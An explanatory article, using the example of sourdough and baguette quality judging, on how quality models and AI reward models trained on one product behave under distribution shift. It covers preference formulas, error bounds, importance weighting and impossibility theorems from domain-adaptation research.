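# Can an AI system trained to judge one product be trusted to judge another?

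## What does a system learn from judging sourdough, and what changes with baguettes?

A quality model is a trained computer system that takes a description, measurement or image of an item and returns a score, a grade or a preference between two items. Bakeries and factories use quality models to inspect their output. AI developers use a type called a reward model, which is trained on people's preferences between AI outputs, usually texts, and then used to guide the training of a chatbot. Developers build a quality model from examples of one product, the source product, and eventually someone wants to use it on another, the target product. A model trained to tell good sourdough from bad will also return a number for a baguette, since a baguette has a crust, a crumb and some acidity too, and that number will look just like the ones it returns for sourdough.

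Statisticians call this problem distribution shift, meaning any difference between the items and verdicts in training and those in use. Bread is a convenient running example because French law and French baking contests have written down a fair amount of what people expect of each product. The two products also overlap, since a baker can raise a baguette with sourdough.

### How verdicts become weights

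Training needs items and labels. A label is the reference verdict on an item, such as an expert's score or a laboratory measurement. The model receives each item as a set of features, or cues, such as how open the crumb is and how dark the crust is.

In the simplest arrangement the labels are scores. Suppose an expert has scored several hundred sourdough loaves from 0 to 10, and suppose the model's own score is a weighted sum of the cues,

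$$s(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_kx_k,$$

where each $x$ is the value of one cue and each $w$ is the weight on it. Regression, the standard technique, picks the weights that make the squared differences between the model's scores and the expert's as small as possible over the training loaves. A neural network replaces the weighted sum with a more flexible function, and from a photograph it can also work out cues of its own. The aim stays the same: agreement with the labels on the items in the training set.

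Beaudin and Wattie (2013), in *Determining Bread Quality Using Machine Vision*, describe a small system for grading baguette crumb. It was a student project at McGill University for the bakery company Première Moisson, where one quality-control expert graded the crumb by eye. A webcam photographs the cut surface, and software turns every pixel black or white, with the shadowed pores in black. The program then computes the density of the pores, the share of the surface they take up, their average area, how much that area varies, and how far they lie from the centre line. A neural network learns to match these measurements to the expert's grade, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), using 70% of the graded samples for training and 15% each for validation and testing. Beaudin and Wattie had not yet collected enough graded samples to measure how well the network classified, so the project is evidence about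 design, not accuracy. The network receives only pore measurements, so a limp or sour baguette with good pores would get a good grade. Each variety of baguette has its own network, trained only on samples of that variety. This is a cautious choice, but it means that every new variety needs a large set of expert grades.

Labels can also come as comparisons. People often find it easier to pick the better of two loaves than to put a number on either, and most reward models learn from choices of that sort. The usual formula carries the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It assumes that each loaf has a hidden score $s$ and that the probability of an expert preferring loaf $i$ to loaf $j$ depends on the gap between the two scores:

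$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}$$

If two loaves score 6 and 5, the gap is 1, and the formula gives a 73% probability that the expert will prefer the first loaf. Equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the weights until the model assigns high probabilities to the preferences experts expressed.

One step of this training, with invented numbers, shows what the model learns. All weights start at zero, so the model gives each loaf in the first sourdough pair a 50% chance of being preferred. The expert prefers the loaf that is 2 points more acidic and 1 point more open; the two are equally crisp. The training rule changes each weight by the winner's score on that cue minus the loser's, multiplied by the probability the model gave the loser (0.5) and by a small step size (say 0.1). The weight on acidity rises by 0.10, the weight on openness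 rises by 0.05, and the weight on crispness doesn't change. Thousands of further pairs refine the weights in the same way.

A weight records which cues went along with good verdicts in the training loaves, but not why they did. Perhaps the expert likes sourness, or perhaps the sour loaves had fermented longer and the expert liked the aroma that came with it. The update is the same either way. A cue that predicts quality in the training data without being what makes the item good is called a shortcut. A weight of zero is just as hard to interpret. The expert may not have cared about crispness, the training loaves may all have been about equally crisp, or nobody may have measured it. Which explanation is true makes no difference to the results on sourdough, so a user who looks only at those results cannot tell.

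Training on pairs determines only the gaps between scores. If you add 3 to every loaf's score, the gaps stay the same, and so does every probability. A model trained only on pairs therefore has no natural zero or pass mark, and somebody has to add these from outside.

### What French rules and juries ask of the two breads

Article 3 of the French bread decree, *Décret n°93-1074 du 13 septembre 1993* (published by Légifrance), reserves the term *pain au levain*, sourdough bread, for bread whose crumb has a pH of at most 4.3 and contains at least 900 parts per million of endogenous acetic acid. A lower pH means stronger acidity. Acetic acid is the acid in vinegar, and "endogenous" means that the fermentation produced it, so added vinegar does not count. Espace Pain Info's *Le pain* (2025), an information sheet from the French bread trade, repeats both limits and describes a slightly acid taste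 as characteristic of the bread. Concours MOF's *Epreuve finale Groupe I* (2018), the rules for the bakery final of the 26th Meilleur Ouvrier de France, a national competition for craftspeople, provides for a laboratory to check the candidates' sourdough loaves on the same two measures.

Why two? The French baking institute INBP explains the chemistry in a technical bulletin, *Spécial levain* (2019). The pH captures how strong the acidity is, but the taste also depends on which acids are present. Lactic acid is mildly tart, like fresh cheese, while acetic acid is sharper and more aggressive. Bakers express the balance as a fermentation quotient,

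$$QF = \frac{\text{lactic acid (g/kg)}/90}{\text{acetic acid (g/kg)}/60},$$

which compares the numbers of molecules of the two acids. In a sourdough starter lactic acid can outweigh acetic acid five to ten times, which works out at a quotient between about 3.3 and 6.7. A baker can measure pH in the bakehouse by blending 10 g of crumb with 90 g of distilled water and dipping in a meter for some twenty seconds. Acetic acid requires a laboratory. A quality model built on cheap measurements would thus probably contain pH and lack the other half of the legal definition.

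Article 2 of the decree sets different rules for traditional French bread, the category that includes the *baguette de tradition*. The rules apply to loaves of any shape. They limit the dough to wheat flour, drinking water and salt, with small allowances of bean, soya and malted wheat flour, and they forbid additives and freezing. The baker may use yeast, sourdough or both, and there is no acidity requirement. A baguette raised on sourdough can therefore be a *tradition*, and it may also carry the words "au levain" if its crumb meets the two limits in Article 3, so some loaves belong to both categories.

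A mediocre loaf can still meet the decree's requirements for its name, though, so the contests are a better guide to what counts as a good baguette. The jury of the Paris competition judged its 143 entries on appearance, taste, baking, crumb and *alvéolage* (the pattern of holes in the crumb), and also took account of size and salt, according to Ville de Paris' *La meilleure baguette de Paris 2026 se déguste… dans le 14e arrondissement* (2026). The French bakers' confederation has a more explicit grid for its national contest. Under CNBPF's *Règlement du 12ème concours de la meilleure baguette de tradition française*, which governed the May 2026 contest, the jury awards up to 20 points each for appearance, crust (colour and crispness), aroma, crumb (colour and holes), taste and chew. Competitors may use sourdough, but the grid has no line for acidity, while it explicitly includes crispness.

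Whether sourness actively counts against a baguette is harder to establish. Trade descriptions suggest that it does. Espace Pain Info's *Pain & Farine* (2022) contrasts the mild, delicate flavour of the traditional baguette with the slight acidity of pain au levain. The firmest evidence is a draft specification for a premium baguette under the Label Rouge, a French state quality mark. INAO's *Cahier des charges Label Rouge Baguette de pain de tradition française* requires sourdough for its aroma, but limits it to 80 g of stiff sourdough (or 150 g of liquid) per kilogram of flour. The stated reasons include favouring lactic acid and keeping the baguette from becoming too marked in character, in contrast to the acetic acid of pains au levain. For a pain au levain, INBP gives a dose of 400 to 600 g per kilogram of flour. This suggests that each bread has an optimum acidity, and that the baguette's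 is much lower. Between the two optima, more acidity improves a pain au levain and spoils a baguette.

The crumb is the only cue that bakers have a mature technique for measuring. The American Society of Baking's *Crumb Analysis* describes how a technician photographs a slice under controlled light and software computes the size, shape and uniformity of the cells (the holes), the thickness of their walls, the porosity and the colour. The C-Cell instrument, used in large bakeries since the early 2000s, measures 48 such parameters. These measurements don't by themselves show whether the bread is good. The same page reports that industrial baguettes have a higher porosity than traditional ones, and that too much water or too little salt produces a structure like Swiss cheese. A judge that equated high porosity with high quality would prefer the industrial baguette, and might also prefer one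 made with too much water or too little salt.

Descriptions of sourdough also disagree about the crumb it should have. Espace Pain Info calls its texture compact. INBP describes it as denser than ordinary bread, with irregular holes. The Sourdough School's *What Is Crumb Texture in Sourdough Bread* says bakers often prefer an open crumb in wet-dough artisan loaves and a denser one in wholegrain bread, though it is a weaker source because the school sells baking courses. Sourdough is itself a family of products, so a model trained on one kind may already be outside its training when it judges another.

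### Four ways in which the baguettes can differ

The differences between sourdough and baguettes harm a quality model in different ways, and the standard terms classify these differences by what has changed.

In *covariate shift*, the items look different, but the rule linking their features to quality stays the same. Suppose the training loaves had compact crumbs, between 3 and 6 on a ten-point scale of openness, while the baguettes lie between 6 and 9, and a given degree of openness deserves the same credit in both. What the judge correctly learned about openness still applies, but it now has to score values it has rarely met. This is the mildest of the four cases, but it can still cause errors. A model fitted between 3 and 6 may have learned that more open is better, which is true in that range. It will then apply the same trend at 9 and beyond, where the holes are a sign of too much water,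 because no training loaf was open enough to correct it.

*Concept shift* is a change in the rule itself, so that the same feature gets a different verdict. For example, a vinegary taste in the crumb is not a fault in a pain au levain, but the draft baguette specification is meant to prevent it. More sourdough loaves in the training set would not help, because each would reinforce a weight on acidity that is wrong for baguettes. Cues have reversed in this way in quality models for real products.

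The boundary between these two kinds of shift depends partly on how we describe the items. If the list of cues included the kind of bread, a single rule could cover both products ("acidity helps a sourdough and hurts a baguette"), and the move to baguettes would count as covariate shift to a value of the new cue that never occurred in training. This relabelling is legitimate, but it doesn't help the sourdough judge, because its data contain only one kind of bread and so no information about what changes with the other.

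A third possibility is that only the share of good items changes, while good loaves and bad loaves each look the same as before. The national baguette contest draws its entrants from the winners of regional contests, so it should have a far smaller share of bad baguettes than a random street of bakeries. Suppose that half the training items were good, and that a certain combination of cues is three times as common among good items as among bad ones. An item with those cues then has a 75% probability of being good. If nine in ten items at the national contest are good, the odds become 3 × 9 = 27 to 1, and the probability rises to 96%. A model that still assumes half the items are good underestimates this probability for every entrant, but it ranks the entrants in the right order, because the change multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor.

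The fourth difference is a *missing cue*, something that matters for the new product but that the model does not take into account. Crispness is one example, because the national jury scores it but a photograph of a slice does not show it. Acidity is a subtler example. Two baguettes can have the same pH even though one contains mostly lactic acid and tastes mild, while the other contains a good deal of acetic acid and tastes sharp. A model that receives only pH cannot distinguish their acidity, however its weights are adjusted. Fixing a missing cue has to start with a new measurement, whereas correcting a wrong weight on a cue already in the data needs only new labels.

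### Two baguettes in the wrong order

An invented example combines several of these differences in one calculation. Each loaf is scored from 0 to 10 on four cues: crumb openness, acidity, crust darkness and crust crispness. The sourdough judge, a quality model trained on sourdough, has weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0 for these cues, in that order. A baguette expert's taste corresponds to weights of 0.4, −0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. Baguette A is mild and very crisp, with scores of 7, 2, 5 and 9. Baguette B is sour, darker and rather soft in the crust, with scores of 7, 7, 7 and 4.

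The judge's scores are

$$A: 3.5 + 0.6 + 1.0 + 0 = 5.1 \qquad B: 3.5 + 2.1 + 1.4 + 0 = 7.0$$

and the expert's are

$$A: 2.8 - 0.6 + 0.5 + 5.4 = 8.1 \qquad B: 2.8 - 2.1 + 0.7 + 2.4 = 3.8$$

The judge scores B 1.9 points higher than A, while the expert scores A 4.3 points higher than B. Taking the cues one at a time shows where this 6.2-point difference comes from.

| Cue | B minus A | B's lead with the judge's weights | B's lead with the expert's weights | Change |
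|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crumb openness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Acidity | +5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | −3.0 |
| Crust darkness | +2 | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Crust crispness | −5 | 0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Total | | +1.9 | −4.3 | −6.2 |

Acidity and crispness contribute 3.0 points each (48%), and darkness contributes 3%. The weights on openness also differ, 0.5 against 0.4. This has no effect here because the two baguettes are equally open, but it could matter for a pair that differs in openness.

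Correcting either of the two big errors alone would restore the expert's order. A leads by 1.1 points if only the acidity weight is changed, to −0.3, or if only the crispness weight is changed, to 0.6. Correcting only the darkness weight leaves B ahead by 1.7. If the user deletes the acidity cue instead of correcting its weight, B still wins by 0.4 because of the colour of its crust.

The two errors are equal in size here but different in kind. Acidity was in the training data and had a weight that was right for sourdough, so this part of the reversal is concept shift. Crispness had no weight and acts as a missing cue. If the bakery had recorded crispness but the sourdough expert was indifferent to it, a set of labelled baguettes would be enough to repair the judge. If nobody recorded it, someone must first measure it, either with an instrument or by biting into the bread.

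The French documents give some support to the directions of the invented weights, but less to their sizes. Crispness shares one of six equal lines in the national grid with crust colour, so an expert who weights it above everything else is an exaggeration. The fixed penalty on acidity is also a simplification, because the premium baguette must contain a little sourdough. A pair of experts with less extreme weights would produce fewer reversals, but the arithmetic would work the same way.

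### Ranking, score and pass mark

People who say they trust a quality model may mean that they trust its ranking (this baguette is better than that one), its absolute score (this baguette deserves a 7), or its pass/fail decision (this baguette may go on sale). The Paris contest uses pass/fail decisions and ranking in one afternoon. Of about 140 baguettes submitted in 2026, slightly more than 100 met the basic requirements of length and weight, according to the Swiss broadcaster SRF's *Baguette-Wettstreit in Paris*. A ruler and scales are enough to check those requirements, but finding the best baguette required tasting, which took the jury almost four hours.

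*Ranking accuracy* measures success at ordering. It is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the item that the reference verdict prefers, and guessing gives 50%. On the single pair A and B the sourdough judge scores zero, but a hand-picked pair is no measure of a model. To see how the judge might do on baguettes at large, suppose that the four cues vary independently of one another, by equal amounts and in the usual bell-shaped way. The correlation between the judge's scores and the expert's then follows from the weights alone:

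$$\rho = \frac{0.5 \cdot 0.4 + 0.3 \cdot (-0.3) + 0.2 \cdot 0.1 + 0 \cdot 0.6}{0.616 \times 0.787} \approx 0.27$$

Each number in the denominator is the length of one list of weights, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A correlation of 0.27 corresponds to a ranking accuracy of $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(0.27)/\pi$, or about 59%. This is slightly better than chance, mostly because of the crumb. Correcting the acidity weight alone would raise the accuracy to about 72%, and correcting the crispness weight alone would raise it to about 76%. Either correction was enough to put A above B, but neither makes the judge accurate enough to rely on.

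For absolute scores the common measure is *R²*, the share of the variation in the reference scores that the model's predictions account for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (\text{reference} - \text{prediction})^2}{\sum (\text{reference} - \text{average reference})^2}$$

A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always giving the average. On a new product it can fall below zero. Take five baguettes to which an expert gives 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and a model that orders them perfectly but is 2 points too generous to each. The squared errors add up to 20 and the variation around the average to 10, so R² is −1, while ranking accuracy is 100%. (Some studies print the squared correlation under the same name. By that formula the generous model would get a perfect 1, so it pays to check which of the two a study means.)

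Pass/fail decisions depend on where the pass mark is set. With a mark of 7, the expert passes two of these five baguettes and the generous model passes four. Conversely, a model that ranks the excellent baguettes in the wrong order, and the dreadful ones too, may still pass and fail the right ones. A pass rule can also be a checklist. The draft Label Rouge specification has seven criteria, including five cuts on the crust, a minimum average weight of 250 g and a crust colour anywhere from blond to brown, and a baguette conforms if it meets at least five of them. Under such a rule, a darker crust earns nothing extra, however much weight a model gives to darkness.

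The standard for a single product can also change over time. Ville de Paris' *Devenez jury du Grand Prix de la baguette de tradition française 2018* (2018) lists limits of 55 to 65 cm and 250 to 300 g for that year's contest. For 2026 the city gives 55 to 60 cm and 250 to 255 g, so a baguette of 62 cm and 280 g would have qualified in 2018 but not in 2026. The city's 2026 criteria also list the pattern of holes separately and omit smell, which was included in 2018, although SRF's reporter still saw the jurors sniffing the bread. A model trained on the 2018 verdicts would be judging by an outdated standard in 2026, and the printed criteria would be an imperfect guide to how much the jury's behaviour had changed.

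The last measure, *calibration*, applies to the model's stated confidence. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right in about 87% of the cases where it states 87% confidence. For the two baguettes, the Bradley–Terry formula converts the judge's gap of 1.9 into a probability of 0.87 that an expert will prefer B. The baguette expert's own scores, used in the same formula, imply about 0.01. One pair cannot show that a model is badly calibrated, because even a well-calibrated model is wrong in about 13% of the cases where it states 87%. A user would need many labelled pairs of baguettes to find out. The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, not how closely the items resemble the training loaves, so a gap of 1.9 yields 87% for baguettes just as it does for sourdoughs.

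## Can anything be guaranteed before the new product has been tested?

Suppose a bakery has an AI judge trained on sourdough, the verdicts used to train it, and a few thousand ungraded baguettes. Before paying a baguette expert, the bakery wants to know how badly the judge could do on baguettes. Statistical learning theory can put a limit on the error, but only under some assumption about how baguette verdicts relate to sourdough verdicts. The bakery can sometimes use the ungraded baguettes to show that such an assumption is false, but it can't use them to confirm that the assumption is true.

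### A limit on the error

The standard result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It covers pass/fail verdicts, and error means the share of items on which the model departs from the reference verdict. If a model $h$ has error $\varepsilon_S(h)$ on the source product and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ on the target product, then

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}d + \lambda.$$

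The source error is easy to measure on graded sourdoughs held back from training. The distance $d$ describes how different the two products are for this type of model. Two rules that the model could have learned may disagree more often on one bread than on the other, and $d$ is twice the largest gap between those two rates for any pair of rules. Finally, λ is the error on sourdoughs plus the error on baguettes for the single rule that makes this sum smallest.

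The proof has three steps, shown here with example numbers. Suppose the judge is wrong on 8% of sourdoughs, half the distance is 0.25, and the best single rule is wrong on 2% of sourdoughs and 3% of baguettes, so λ is 0.05. Whenever the judge and the best rule disagree, one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 8 + 2 = 10% of sourdoughs. Because half the distance is 0.25, that rate can be at most 25 points higher on baguettes, or 35%. The best rule is wrong on 3% of baguettes, so the judge is wrong on at most 35 + 3 = 38%.

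If the best single rule instead misjudges 10% of sourdoughs and 30% of baguettes, λ is 0.40 and the limit on the judge's error rate rises to 73%. That guarantee is useless, because a coin toss is wrong only 50% of the time. Even the 38% is only an upper limit, and the judge may do much better.

The bakery can estimate $d$ without any baguette verdicts by training a second classifier to tell sourdoughs from baguettes and measuring how often it is correct. If the best classifier of the right type is correct 62.5% of the time on an equal mix of the two, half the distance is 2 × 0.625 − 1 = 0.25. If it is always correct, half the distance is 1 and the limit is useless. This would probably happen with photos of whole loaves, since shape alone identifies a baguette, even if shape had nothing to do with the verdicts. The distance depends heavily on which cues the judge receives.

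Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues tested the idea on the task of telling positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. They used clothing reviews as the target and reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchenware as sources. For books and DVDs, the distance alone was well above one half, so the formula gave no meaningful limit on the error. The distance was still useful for choosing a source, because more distant sources led to more errors on clothing.

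The full theorem also adds a large term for estimating $d$ from samples. For a weighted sum of four bread cues with a pass mark, at 95% confidence, this term is about 0.41 with 10,000 ungraded loaves of each bread and 0.14 with 100,000. The theory is therefore more useful for showing what a transfer depends on than for certifying a particular judge. *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) extends the approach to models that give scores by defining a distance that works with any measure of error, but the same limitation applies.

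### Why λ needs a baguette expert

Half of λ's definition is an error rate on baguettes, which nobody can measure without knowing the right verdicts. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that anyone with enough target labels to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source model. They treated λ as negligible for the reviews. That was reasonable, because reviewers praise and complain in many of the same words whatever the product, so one rule can probably judge reviews of every product well.

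Bread offers less reason for confidence. Take the two invented sets of weights from the previous section, and suppose that the sourdough judge always agrees with the sourdough expert and that the cues vary in the same way in both breads. For verdicts on pairs of loaves, the judge's source error and the distance are then both zero. But the sourdough and baguette experts disagree on 41% of pairs. Any single rule must contradict one of them on each of those pairs, so λ is 0.41 and the limit on the judge's error is 41%. That is also its actual error on baguettes, since its ranking accuracy was 59%. The limit comes entirely from λ, and comparing ungraded loaves would have shown no difference between the two products.

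Other versions of the bound contain the same unknown in a different form. One version, in Tian's course slides *Lecture 2* (2024), has a separate term for how much the two rules differ on source items. A bakery could estimate that term without baking any baguettes, but it would need a baguette expert to grade its sourdoughs by baguette standards.

### Counting some sourdoughs more than others

Under covariate shift, the same rule applies to baguettes, so the bakery can reuse its sourdough labels. Suppose another invented judge errs on 5% of tight-crumbed loaves and 20% of open-crumbed ones, for both sourdoughs and baguettes. If 80% of the sourdoughs have a tight crumb, its error on sourdough is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%. If only 30% of the baguettes do, its error on baguettes is 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 20% = 15.5%. The bakery can work this out by looking at the baguettes' crumbs, without judging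 any of the baguettes.

*Importance weighting* does the same calculation loaf by loaf. Each graded sourdough counts in proportion to how much more common its features are among baguettes:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)},$$

where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the frequencies of features $x$ in the target and source products. A tight-crumbed sourdough gets a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and an open-crumbed one gets 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. Among 100 graded sourdoughs the judge makes 4 errors of each kind, and 4 × 0.375 + 4 × 3.5 is again 15.5 per 100. The bound with λ is far looser. The share of open crumbs rises by 50 points, so for a model that can use the crumb as a cue, the limit could not be lower than 8 + 50 = 58%. Assuming that the rule stays the same buys a much sharper answer.

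The price is that most of the evidence now comes from a few loaves. A common measure of the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{100^2}{80 \times 0.375^2 + 20 \times 3.5^2} \approx 39,$$

so the 100 sourdoughs are worth about 39 loaves drawn from the right mix. One error more or less among the 20 open-crumbed loaves moves the estimate by 3.5 points. Statisticians sometimes flatten the weights, for example by taking their square roots, to make the estimate steadier. This raises the effective sample to about 75 here, but the estimated error becomes 11.5%, which is too low.

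Weights can also improve the judge itself. Hidetoshi Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) showed that, with enough data, this ratio is the best weight to train with when the model is too simple to express the true rule. For example, if openness improves a loaf up to a point and then spoils it, a straight line cannot follow the whole curve. Weighting makes the line fit best where most baguettes lie instead of where most sourdoughs lie. A model flexible enough to express the true rule does not need the weights once it has enough data.

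The method fails if the baguettes have features that no sourdough had, such as a much more open crumb. The ratio then has a zero in the denominator, and no weighting of the existing loaves can show what the verdict on those baguettes would be. If very few sourdoughs had those features, the ratio can be calculated, but the result depends almost entirely on those few loaves.

It also breaks down if the rule changes, because reweighting changes how much each sourdough verdict counts but not the verdict itself. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, constructed a pair of cases that fits the ten-point openness scale. Sourdoughs are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and all are good except those between 7 and 9. The judge can only learn a cutoff, passing every loaf below it and failing every loaf above it. Its best cutoff on sourdoughs is 7, which wrongly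 fails the good loaves between 9 and 10. All the baguettes fall between 9 and 10. If they are good, as sourdoughs with that crumb are, the unweighted judge is wrong about every baguette and the reweighted judge is right about them all. If they are bad, the results are reversed. The graded sourdoughs and the ungraded baguettes are the same in both cases, so the bakery cannot tell from its data whether reweighting will help or harm the judge.

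### Two worlds with the same baguettes

That example illustrates a general argument. The bakery could have the same graded sourdoughs and ungraded baguettes in two possible worlds. In one, the baguette expert passes the mild baguettes and fails the sour ones, while in the other, the expert gives every baguette the opposite verdict.

Any method of training or correcting a judge receives the same data in both worlds, so it produces the same judge. Each baguette this judge gets right in one world it gets wrong in the other, so its two error rates add up to 100%. If it errs on 10% of baguettes in one world, it errs on 90% in the other. No method can therefore guarantee a lower error rate in both worlds than the 50% achieved by tossing a coin. Using a larger model or adding more sourdoughs would not help, because these would also be the same in both worlds.

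Ben-David, Luu and colleagues show that a judge trained on the source can fail on the target even if we exclude the second world as perverse by assuming covariate shift, which means that identical items get identical verdicts in both products. Suppose the source items sit on the odd marks of a fine scale and are all bad, while the target items sit on the even marks and are all good. No mark occurs in both products, so covariate shift holds trivially. The two products are also spread along the scale in almost the same way, so the distance between them is tiny. Yet a cutoff learned from the source will be wrong about practically every target item. Real loaves are similar, because if a bakery records pH and pore size to enough decimal places, no baguette will match any sourdough exactly.

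They prove that covariate shift does not guarantee success when combined with only a small distance or only a small λ. In either case, for any method, there is some possible set of correct verdicts for which it has at least an even chance of misjudging half or more of the target items. The bound shows that a small distance and a small λ together are enough, and adding covariate shift does not strengthen that guarantee.

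A baker could reasonably add the assumption that loaves with almost the same pH deserve almost the same verdict. This rules out the case of the odd and even marks, but it only helps with baguettes that are similar to some of the sourdoughs. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, by Ben-David and Urner, also shows that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible items grows. Four cues on an eleven-point scale allow 14,641 different loaves, and ten cues allow about 26 billion. The paper also describes settings in which most of the examples can be ungraded target items, which are easy to obtain.

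Finding out how often the bakery's judge is wrong is, in general, just as hard as improving it. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. For an arbitrary model, the source data, the ungraded target items and the assumptions made determine the model's target accuracy only if they also determine the correct rule for the target.

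The judge with the two error rates illustrates this. Suppose it simply passes every open-crumbed loaf and fails every tight-crumbed one. Among 100 sourdoughs it wrongly fails 4 good tight loaves and wrongly passes 4 bad open ones. The bakery then observes that 70% of its baguettes have an open crumb. The judge's error on baguettes depends on what the bakery assumes:

| Assumption about the baguettes | Judge's error |
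|---|---|
| A given crumb is as likely to be good as in sourdough | 15.5% |
| Good and bad loaves each look as they do in sourdough, but more are good | 18% |
| A given crumb is as likely to be bad as it was to be good in sourdough | 84.5% |

All three rows are consistent with everything the bakery has seen. Garg and colleagues conclude that any method of estimating accuracy from ungraded items depends on an assumption of this kind, whether or not it is stated, although some of these methods work well on the shifts that occur in practice.

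### Assumptions that bring a guarantee back

If the judge's two error rates carry over to baguettes and only the mix of crumbs changes, its error cannot exceed 20%, whatever the mix. The bakery can know this without seeing the baguettes, provided that each one falls into one of the two crumb classes. *The s-value* (Gupta and Rothenhäusler, 2021) turns this kind of reasoning into a measure of how small a shift would overturn a statistical finding. The s-value runs from 0 to 1, and a value near 1 means that a tiny shift is enough. For the finding that the judge is right more often than wrong, the s-value depends on which shifts the bakery assumes are possible. If only the mix of crumbs can change, the s-value is 0, because no mix overturns the finding. If any kind of shift is possible, an 8% error rate gives a value of 2√(0.92 × 0.08) ≈ 0.54, a little below the 0.6 that Gupta and Rothenhäusler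 treat as a warning sign.

Ungraded baguettes can partly test some of these assumptions. Measuring their crumb and pH shows directly whether they fall within the range of the sourdoughs, as importance weighting requires. These measurements can also refute the assumption in the second row of the table, that good and bad baguettes look the same as good and bad sourdoughs. In the example, 80% of good sourdoughs and 5% of bad ones have an open crumb, so under this assumption the share of baguettes with an open crumb must lie between 5% and 80%. A delivery with 90% open crumbs would refute the assumption, while a share of 70% would be compatible with it but would not prove it.

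A more ambitious assumption is that quality has causes that work the same way in every bread. Too much water or a raw centre, for example, might make any loaf worse. A judge that used only such causes would keep a valid rule when it moved to baguettes, and any remaining difference would be covariate shift. It would have to ignore cues such as acidity, which help with sourdough but affect quality differently in other breads, so it would probably be less accurate on sourdough. The assumption also requires that no relevant cause, such as crispness, is missing from the data. How we describe the causes matters too. The effect of sourness on quality varies between breads, while the effect of being "as sour as this type of bread should be" might not, but to measure that the bakery would already need to know the baguette standard.

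If the training data covers only one kind of bread, nobody can tell stable causes from other useful cues, since both predict the verdicts equally well. Training on several breads makes this partly possible. If acidity raises the score of a pain au levain and lowers that of a brioche, the developer can see that its effect varies. A cue that has the same effect in ten breads is more likely to keep it in an eleventh, but the effect could still reverse.

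Combining several sources can also bring the training data closer to the target. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues prove a version of their bound that uses the distance between the target and a weighted mixture of the sources. Suppose 90% of one bread's loaves have a tight crumb, compared with 10% of another's and 30% of baguettes. Measured by crumb alone, half the distance to baguettes is 0.6 for the first bread and 0.2 for the second. A mixture of one part of the first to three parts of the second has exactly 30% tight crumbs, so its distance to baguettes on this measure is zero. The bound still includes the combined error of the best single rule for the mixture and the baguettes, so the bakery still needs baguette verdicts or an argument that one rule works for all three breads.

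A bakery can get a different kind of guarantee if baguettes can be treated as a random draw from a population of breads. It could test a finished judge on 20 other breads picked at random from that population. If the judge does acceptably on all of them, the bakery can say with 95% confidence that it would fail on fewer than about 14% of such breads. The sample size is 20 however many loaves of each bread the judge grades. The random-draw assumption is doubtful for baguettes, because people choose the next product for commercial reasons, not at random.

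Theory is more encouraging once a few baguettes have been scored, even if the rule has changed. *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Regression* (Cai and Pu, 2024) examines when data from one product help predict scores for another whose rule differs. The answer depends on how much of the difference between the rules remains after subtracting a simple polynomial, such as a constant or a straight-line effect of each cue. In the invented bread example, the weight on acidity changes from +0.3 to −0.3. This is a straight-line difference, so nothing remains and the sourdough data stay valuable. If the difference were more irregular, the sourdough data would improve on the baguette data alone only while the remainder stayed below a threshold, which falls as more baguettes are scored. Cai and Pu also applied their method to wine scores and predicted the quality of red wine better with white-wine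 data added than from red-wine data alone.

### Preference learning and a moving target

Recent theory on reward models addresses shifts caused by the judge itself. Developers train the reward model on answers from an early version of a chatbot, then train the chatbot to score highly on that reward model. As the chatbot changes, its answers become less like those the reward model learned from.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat this as covariate shift, in which people's preferences stay fixed and only the texts change. They show that the usual procedure may fail to produce the best chatbot even with unlimited preference data. If a reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, training finds the best approximation for the chatbot's early answers, but a different one would be better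 for its later answers. They therefore retrain the reward model at intervals with importance weights. These weights are easier to obtain than in the bakery example because they can be calculated directly from the probabilities a language model assigns to texts. In their experiments on summaries and chatbot answers, this method worked better than standard training.

A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so formally there is no problem of unseen features. In practice, the problem takes the form of very large weights. A pair's weight is the product of its two answers' ratios. If the new chatbot makes each of 100 successive words in an answer 5% more likely than the old one did, that answer's ratio is about 131, and two such answers give their pair a weight of about 17,000. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error limit that grows in proportion to the largest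 weight and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of pairs. If the largest weight rises from 1 to 3.5, keeping the same limit requires about twelve times as many pairs. They leave open whether the corrected procedure always reaches the best chatbot.

Other recent guarantees for learning from preferences rest on assumptions of the same kind. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) proves that a language model can learn to match an ideal one from preference pairs, but only by assuming a Bradley–Terry formula that ties people's preferences to the ideal model's probabilities. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) studies agents that learn when a person steps in to correct them. Its limit on the gap between agent and person combines the shift in the situations they meet, the quality of the preference labels, and the error from imperfect training. The label-quality part plays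 a role similar to λ, since no amount of data on the situations alone can reduce it.

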